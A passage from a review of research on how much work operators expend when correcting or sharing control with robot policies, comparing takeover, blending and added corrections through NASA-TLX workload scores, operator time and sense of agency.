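| Performance | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Effort | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Frustration | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| **Raw score** | | **45.0** | **46.7** |
| **Weighted score** | | **56.7** | **50.0** |

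The takeover has the lower raw score, but the nudges have the lower weighted score because this person considers physical demand irrelevant. A study should therefore say whether its scores are raw or weighted and publish all six ratings.

Neither the raw nor the weighted form of NASA-TLX is clearly better. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two. The raw form was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. NASA's app makes the paired comparisons used for weighting optional.

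It is less clear whether the six ratings belong in one score. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) entry lists a validity test for the original work, but no reliability measure or test of whether the scales form a single factor. Hart notes that the ratings often rise and fall together, and takes this as a sign that they measure parts of the same thing. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites both a suggestion that one overall rating would be enough and a warning that a combined score can hide where the workload comes from.

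Scores also depend on context. A task can seem easy after a hard one, and different people use different parts of the scale. Hart saw no single score above which workload is too high across different tasks, so a score of 45 means little without a comparison under the same conditions.

The questionnaire can detect work that logs miss. Hart cites research showing that just watching for rare events can create a very high workload. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the human's share of the actions fell by a factor of nine or ten, but raw workload scores fell only by about half (from 56.5 to 25.3 on a basketball task, for example), probably in part because people still had to watch for failures. The score also covers frustration and performance, so it need not fall in proportion to the amount of work.

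The control device can also affect the ratings. In *Breaking Down the Barriers* (Audonnet, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), 74 people in Britain and Japan stacked cubes by teleoperation. A sensor glove paired with a small robot arm caused the most physical strain and frustration. Comparing takeovers through such a glove with nudges through a good joystick would partly compare the devices themselves. The study has a similar problem, because the arm with the lowest mental workload was the one used in Japan, so robot and country changed together.

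### Equal budgets that aren't equal

Comparisons of training data usually give each method an equal budget, such as the same number of episodes or the same recording time. Ai and colleagues compared 100 extra demonstrations with 100 corrected episodes, and Li and colleagues gave each mode an hour of recordings. Methods with equal budgets can still require quite different amounts of work from the operator.

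Suppose a demonstration takes 40 seconds, a corrected run takes 60, and the operator needs 30 seconds to reset the objects after each. The operator watches every corrected run throughout. The table gives the total operator time under three budgets:

| What the methods have in common | Demonstrations | Runs with one takeover | Runs with ten nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 episodes | 70 min | 90 min | 90 min |
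| 60 minutes of recordings | 105 min | 90 min | 90 min |
| 20 minutes of active control | 35 min | 120 min | 90 min |

Demonstrations take the least operator time when each method gets the same number of episodes, but the most when each gets the same recording time. Matching the time operators spend in active control takes 80 takeover runs but only 30 demonstrations, so the robot visits far more situations in the takeover runs. Even equal operator time would not mean equal effort, because some minutes are harder than others.

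Logs usually leave out part of this time. *Mulligan* (2026), a method for collecting data on robots, notes that its recorded times exclude resets, object placement and the operator's pauses. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) includes resets and reports about 48 seconds per teleoperated demonstration, or two hours for 150. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, reduce the work of resetting by having one policy do a task and another undo it, so a person resets the objects only when the robot fails to.

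A more useful figure for comparing training methods would be

success gained per operator minute = (success rate after training − success rate before) / operator minutes

Operator minutes should include all the time the operator is occupied. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which measures the human effort of testing robots, counts time spent running the robot, placing and resetting objects, monitoring, and recording the outcome. A study of corrections should also count pauses and time spent switching, and report one-time setup and operator training separately.

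If 90 operator minutes raise a policy's success rate from 40 to 70 percent, the gain is 0.33 points per minute. A method that raises it from 40 to 64 percent in 60 minutes gains 0.40 points per minute but produces a worse policy. Gains also tend to shrink as success approaches 100 percent, so comparisons should start from the same policy and show its success after several amounts of operator time. The measured success rates are also uncertain. With 20 test runs before and 20 after, a gain of 30 points has a standard error of about 15, so the first method's 0.33 points per minute has a standard error of about 0.17.

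The time limit for the tests also affects measured success. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compares policies trained on demonstrations from better and worse teleoperators in two simulated tasks. On one task, most of the gap in success at the usual 25-second limit came from runs that finished late, which a longer limit counted as successes. On the other, most of the gap remained with a longer limit. The study suggests reporting success at several time limits.

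Studies should report workload ratings alongside the gain per minute, because operators may not be able to keep up an efficient but exhausting method for a whole shift. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also recommends reporting human, robot and computing hours together, since methods often save one by using more of another. It warns that leaving out human effort makes robots look more autonomous than they are.

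### People, practice and inconclusive results

Operators can differ from each other more than correction modes do. Ai and colleagues had three people with different levels of experience correct a robot that was hanging up mugs. In the first round, they were in control for 16.1, 34.6 and 16.4 percent of the time. By the end of the third round, the cumulative shares were 11.8, 19.9 and 14.7 percent. If one operator had tested takeovers and another had tested nudges, the gap between them could have hidden any difference between the modes. Having each person use both modes avoids this problem.

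Operators also improve with practice, as Mandlekar and colleagues' phone users did, so whichever mode they try second has an advantage. Zhang and colleagues randomised the order in which each person used the methods. Randomising helps less when one mode teaches skills that carry over to the other, and long practice beforehand may work better. When the policy is also learning, interventions may fall because the policy has improved, the operator has improved, or both.

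Some results come from very few people. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) reports an effort rating of 90 out of 100 for one operator in one session, and cautions against generalising from it. Only five people rated Zhang and colleagues' two real-robot tasks. Their workload comparison reports p < 0.01, using a test that compares each person's ratings of two methods. With one pair of ratings per person, that test can't produce a p-value below 0.03, even if all five prefer the same method, so the result must combine tasks or count several ratings per person.

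In other studies, the operators are the researchers. Fleet-DAgger used its own authors for all the teleoperation and resets in its experiment with real robots, and BlenDAgger used two of its authors for expert corrections. Such operators know the robot's weaknesses and switch quickly, so they probably find the work easier than a new employee would. They also hope a particular method will win, which can influence when they step in and how they rate the work.

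Small studies can also miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't show that two modes are equally demanding. Suppose ten people rate both modes, and the nudges score three points lower on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 14 points lower to 8 points higher. The nudges might be much easier than the other mode or noticeably harder. Testing about 36 people would narrow the margin to five points either way. BlenDAgger's workload result was similarly inconclusive.

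To support a claim that two modes are equally demanding, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, such as ten points, and check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction. Even then, the questionnaire may have missed a real difference. Hart found it almost impossible to tell from published studies whether a null result meant that the workload was the same or that the questionnaire wasn't sensitive enough.

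## What each mode costs the operator

*SAPS* (Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering) comes closest to comparing correction modes from the operator's side. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave people a gamepad and the same policy, the VLA π0.5, and changed only how the software combined the gamepad input with the policy's output.

### Takeover and blending around one policy

People used plain teleoperation and three shared modes:

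- **Takeover:** α drops to 0 whenever the operator moves the stick.
- **Equal blending:** α is 0.5 whenever the operator moves the stick.
- **Agreement-weighted blending:** α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. The policy keeps more than 95 percent of the control when the commands are less than 60 degrees apart, and less than 5 percent when they are more than 120 degrees apart. At right angles, each side has half.

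In all three shared modes, the policy regains full control of the arm as soon as the operator lets go. Switching therefore takes almost no time, and a gamepad, unlike a sensor glove, can't be misaligned with the robot's pose when the operator takes control. Takeover is probably easier here than in many systems that collect training data.

Fourteen people put cups on plates and objects into drawers in simulation. Thirteen of them also used a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They tried each task three times per mode, in a balanced order, without knowing which mode was active. The time limits were 30 seconds in simulation and 50 seconds on the real robot.

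Results in simulation:

| Control | Success | Time | Active control | NASA-TLX, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 13.3 s | 0% | – |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 23.2 s | 100% | 49.0 (18.6) |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 21.4 s | 32.2% | 32.2 (13.6) |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 17.8 s | 46.5% | 53.1 (18.0) |
| Agreement-weighted blending | 75.0% | 20.3 s | 42.9% | 31.1 (18.2) |

Results on the real robot:

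| Control | Success | Time | Active control | NASA-TLX, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 44.8 s | 0% | – |
| Teleoperation | 34.5% | 42.4 s | 100% | 53.8 (18.7) |
| Takeover | 77.4% | 37.8 s | 44.3% | 36.2 (18.6) |
| Equal blending | 64.3% | 34.4 s | 45.4% | 38.5 (18.4) |
| Agreement-weighted blending | 67.2% | 36.1 s | 43.0% | 41.2 (11.7) |

The times cover only successful runs, so equal blending can be both the fastest shared mode in simulation and the least successful. The workload scores are raw NASA-TLX.

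On the real robot, all three shared modes clearly beat teleoperation on success and workload. Takeover had the best averages, but the researchers tested each shared mode only against teleoperation. Takeover's success rate was 13 points higher than equal blending's, but with about 78 attempts per mode, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 14. The two modes' workload scores differ by only 2.3 points.

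In simulation, equal blending did no better than teleoperation on success. It also didn't lower workload, probably because one task required a long movement against the policy. Takeover and agreement-weighted blending both give the operator nearly all the control during such a movement.

Equal blending also shows that time in active control is a poor substitute for asking people about workload. In simulation, people were active for a similar share of the run with equal blending (46.5 percent) and agreement-weighted blending (42.9 percent), but they rated the workload at 53.1 for the first and 31.1 for the second. The study's headline workload reductions, 20.8 percent in simulation and 28.2 percent on the real robot, are averages across the three shared modes, so they don't show this difference.

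Preferences followed the same pattern. In simulation, agreement-weighted blending received 7 of 14 first-place votes and takeover received 6. On the real robot, takeover received 6 of 13, equal blending 4, agreement-weighted blending 3 and teleoperation none.

### How skill changes the comparison

Teleoperation was hard for these participants, who had little depth perception and little time. Practised operators succeed at it much more often. On ten other simulated tasks, one expert succeeded 98.8 percent of the time with teleoperation and between 92.6 and 97.4 percent with the shared modes. But with the shared modes, the expert took 11 to 13 seconds on average instead of 46 and gave input on only 10.8 to 30.0 percent of the steps. On the real robot, with the operator in the same room, blending was significantly faster than teleoperation on only one of three tasks.

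Time limits can also make teleoperation look worse. In another simulated benchmark, tripling the limit raised its success rate from 47.4 to 86.8 percent.

*SAPS* also includes a case study of a man with quadriplegia who has extensive experience of controlling robots. He worked at home, moving large joysticks with his shoulders. The shared modes raised his success rate by 8.3 percent in simulation and cut his task times by 16.9 percent. On the real robot, they cut his times by 15.5 percent and left his success rate unchanged. His workload ratings were:

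| Control | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| Takeover | 25.0 | 36.7 |
| Equal blending | 68.3 | 44.2 |
| Agreement-weighted blending | 28.3 | 40.0 |

On the real robot, he found every shared mode more demanding than steering the arm himself, while the other participants reported the opposite. He ranked teleoperation first in both settings, although in simulation he had rated it more work than two of the shared modes.

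The researchers suggest that his skill explains this. Teleoperation took him about half as much effort as it took the average participant, so the policy had less effort to save. He also had no training with the shared modes and did not know which one was active, which makes the robot hard to anticipate. These are one person's ratings, but they fit Song and colleagues' finding with Assistron that people who were slower with the joystick had a larger drop in frustration when the VLA helped them.

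### Adding corrections to a robot that follows a script

None of the modes in *SAPS* adds the operator's command to the policy's at full strength. *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2021) tested full-strength corrections on three aircraft manufacturing jobs. The robot followed a fixed path instead of a learned policy, and the operator corrected it with a small device that moves in three directions.

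When the robot was moving freely, the operator could use the device to shift it in any of three directions. When it was pressing on a surface, two directions moved the tool along the surface and the third changed how hard it pressed. Pushing against the robot's direction of travel slowed it down or sent it backwards to redo a spot it had missed. A correction lasted as long as the operator held the device off centre.

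The researchers built at least one mistake into each job. When inserting three rivets, the robot missed two of the holes by 3 millimetres. When polishing an engine cover, it pressed too lightly to remove a black mark. When rolling vinyl onto a curved surface, it misaligned one of ten passes, which would leave a crease.

Six people did each job by hand, with added corrections, and with divided control, in which they steered the tool's position throughout while the robot handled its angle. The table gives the average time spent giving input, followed by the total time:

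| Job | By hand | Divided control | Added corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivets | 7.9 of 8.5 s | 34.9 of 64.0 s | 9.8 of 44.3 s |
| Polishing | 7.7 of 7.7 s | 21.5 of 24.1 s | 6.3 of 12.3 s |
| Vinyl | 45.9 of 47.2 s | 46.5 of 82.7 s | 14.7 of 118.6 s |

Added corrections required about 70 percent less input time than divided control on every job. The study counted input slightly differently for the two methods, which probably made the difference look smaller than it was. Holding the device still off centre counted as input with added corrections, but holding it still under divided control did not.

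In Hagenow and colleagues' figures, the vinyl job took 36 seconds longer, although they write that total time also tended to be lower on all three jobs. They had slowed the robot on that job to give people time to spot problems. The slower speed is a drawback of the method, since a robot that moves at full speed may finish a mistake before anyone can correct it.

Participants tended to give added corrections better NASA-TLX ratings for physical demand and effort. Overall workload with added corrections tended to be lower than with divided control for rivets and polishing, and at least comparable for the vinyl. The study had only six participants and reported no significance tests.

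Hagenow and colleagues suggest that operators could use the idle time for a second job, such as sorting parts or correcting another robot. On the vinyl job, they would have about 100 seconds per run for this. But someone sorting parts may not see a crease forming, and the study did not test this. The mistakes also occurred in the same places each time, and participants practised before each recorded run, so they could probably anticipate when the robot would need help.

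### Letting the robot choose the kind of help

A robot could also ask for the help that would solve its current problem with the least effort from the operator. In *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025), a diffusion policy generates 50 possible continuations of the robot's motion. The software estimates how uncertain the robot would still be after each kind of help, and favours kinds that need less input. If the continuations split into two clear groups, the operator only has to choose between them, for example left or right. If they differ mainly in one direction, the operator corrects only that direction. If they spread out in every direction, the operator takes over.

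Ten people helped a robot arm pick up a workpiece, fit it into a holder and drop it into one of two bins. The robot had no camera, so it could not tell where the workpiece was, how the holder was turned or which bin was correct. In the comparison condition, the robot asked for a full takeover whenever it was uncertain. Everyone finished the task in both conditions, though two people had to repeat a run after an error.

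The mix of modes took significantly less time and input. Part of the reduction in input comes from the study's weighting, which counts each time step of takeover five times as much as a time step of correction. The reduction in time doesn't depend on that weighting.

NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly, overall or on any of the six scales, though a study of ten people could easily miss a difference. Seven of the ten preferred the mix, while the other three liked having just one mode and more control.

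### Workload while collecting training data

In all of these studies, the robot did not learn from the operator's help. Smith and colleagues, however, measured workload while novices corrected a policy for later training, but their comparison of blending and takeover was inconclusive. Other studies of corrections for training measure some of the demands on the operator.

*Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) compares three devices for correcting the same base policy over the same number of runs. On both real tasks, total collection time was shorter with a leader arm that moves with the robot than with a keyboard or a virtual-reality controller. The researchers attribute this to operators recognising failures more accurately and making shorter, finer corrections. They also argue that the virtual-reality controller tires operators in tasks that require millimetre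 precision, because it gives them nothing to rest against.

In *ReDex* (2026), the operator corrects a robot hand by physically moving one or more of its fingers while the policy controls the rest. An operator was correcting at least one finger for 24.0 percent of the recorded time. With screwdrivers, the share ranged from 38.8 to 83.6 percent, depending on the screwdriver's size. These figures omit failed attempts and resets, so they understate the operator's total time. They also count one guided finger the same as three.

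*PAKT* (2026) compares guiding a robot's arm by hand with controlling it through a SpaceMouse while the robot learns by trial and error. It measures how long the first demonstrations took and how often the operator intervened. However, the study had only one trained operator, who knew which device was in use. The researchers call for a study with several users before anyone concludes that hand guidance is better.

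Several larger comparisons of hand guidance use complete demonstrations rather than corrections. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot by moving its arm, using a joystick or making hand gestures. Moving the arm led to the shortest demonstrations and the lowest workload. Workload was also lower with direct arm movement in *DexDirect* (2026), which scored 2.01 on an adapted NASA-TLX, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two teleoperation systems. People didn't have to translate their movements into the robot's, but they did have to move the arm's mass.

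Pushing on a handle probably also trades mental effort for physical effort. It could be easier than a hand-guided demonstration, because the policy supplies most of the motion, or harder, because the operator may have to push against the policy.

Takeovers can also be less efficient than demonstrations. All eight participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study took longer, relative to the shortest way to finish, when correcting the robot than when demonstrating, perhaps because a takeover starts wherever the policy has left the robot.

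### What the comparisons leave out

No study here compares all the modes. The table lists those that used a workload questionnaire while people helped a running robot:

| Study | People | What they compared | Trained a policy on the corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAPS* | 14 in simulation, 13 on a real robot | Teleoperation, takeover and two kinds of blending | No |
| Hagenow and colleagues | 6 | Manual work, divided control and added corrections | No |
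| Hagenow and Shah | 10 | Takeover alone and a mix of takeovers, corrections and choices | No |
| Song and colleagues | 17 | Joystick, VLA alone and both together | No |
| Smith and colleagues | 14 | Takeover and blending | Yes |

None of these studies directly compares the workload of added corrections alone with that of takeovers, and none includes directional advice. Li and colleagues compared added corrections and takeovers as training data, but did not ask operators about workload.

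Most of the table therefore describes how well a person and a robot work together, which can mislead someone who wants to train a policy. Suppose a takeover run takes 90 seconds of the operator's time and a nudged run takes 60. If the policy needs 50 takeover runs or 100 nudged runs to reach the same success rate, takeover takes 75 minutes in total and nudging takes 100. If nudges instead train the policy faster, as Xu and colleagues' book-flipping results suggest they can, their time advantage grows. A workload study with a fixed policy can't show which of these will happen.

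The operator's work also changes as the policy learns. In Ai and colleagues' mug-hanging task, each of three operators collected 75 episodes over three rounds, and between 40 and 55 percent of them needed no takeover, though the operators still had to watch. Once many episodes need no takeover, a mode that makes supervision easier might save more effort than one that makes corrections easier.

The method that people find easiest does not always produce the best data. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice to guide a robot arm by hand than to teleoperate it. Policies trained on the hand-guided demonstrations were best at opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but did worse at pressing hard on a bottle of hand sanitiser.

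### Why some people prefer to keep control

Other studies have found preferences like that of the man in the *SAPS* case study. People in Javdani and colleagues' study tended to prefer ordinary blending, although hindsight optimization was faster. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reviews other examples. In one three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, full autonomy took much less effort than manual control, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

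Collier and colleagues tested how blending affects people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling events. They had 24 people guide a robot arm towards objects with a joystick, with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. After each setting, people rated how much they agreed with statements, for example that the arm had moved as they wanted. As α rose, their sense of agency fell and the arm's path became shorter.

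Losing control of the arm's direction was enough to lower people's ratings. Bad help did not cause the drop, because the robot knew the correct goal throughout. At every setting, the arm moved only when people moved the joystick, and at the speed they chose.

One explanation is that people compare the motion they expect with the motion they get, and the two differ when an operator pushes left but a blend moves the arm diagonally. Collier and colleagues found that ratings were lower when the angle between the operator's command and the executed motion was larger. They suggest that software could monitor this angle during use.

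The angle might not predict the sense of agency as well for added corrections. An operator who nudges a descending gripper to the left expects it to keep descending, so the diagonal motion is what they wanted. An added correction could therefore preserve the sense of agency better than a blend that produces the same motion. Nobody has tested this, and an operator who can't predict the policy's part of the motion might still feel they had lost control.

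Automation doesn't always reduce the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite experiments outside robotics in which assistance increased it. In some high-α runs of their own study, the path was nearly ideal and the agency rating was above neutral.

People's sense of agency also depends on who set up the robot's autonomy. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), people rated household robots with four levels of autonomy. A robot that users had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of agency even though it acted alone, but involving an outside programmer or operator affected that sense. People wanted significantly more control when a mistake could be dangerous, such as when the robot was preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

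Operators may also want control because they don't trust the robot. Song and colleagues' participants trusted Assistron less than the joystick but were more willing to use it again. When the VLA worked alone, they reported the least physical effort and the most frustration, because they could do little except watch it fail.

Letting people set α themselves may not solve the problem. Collier and colleagues gave their participants a dial for setting α and recorded 192 runs. The average α was at or near 0.5, the dial's starting position, in 53.6 percent of runs, near 1 in 20.3 percent and exactly 0 in 4.7 percent. In two-thirds of the runs, nobody turned the dial after the run began. The researchers suspect that adjusting it while steering took too much attention.
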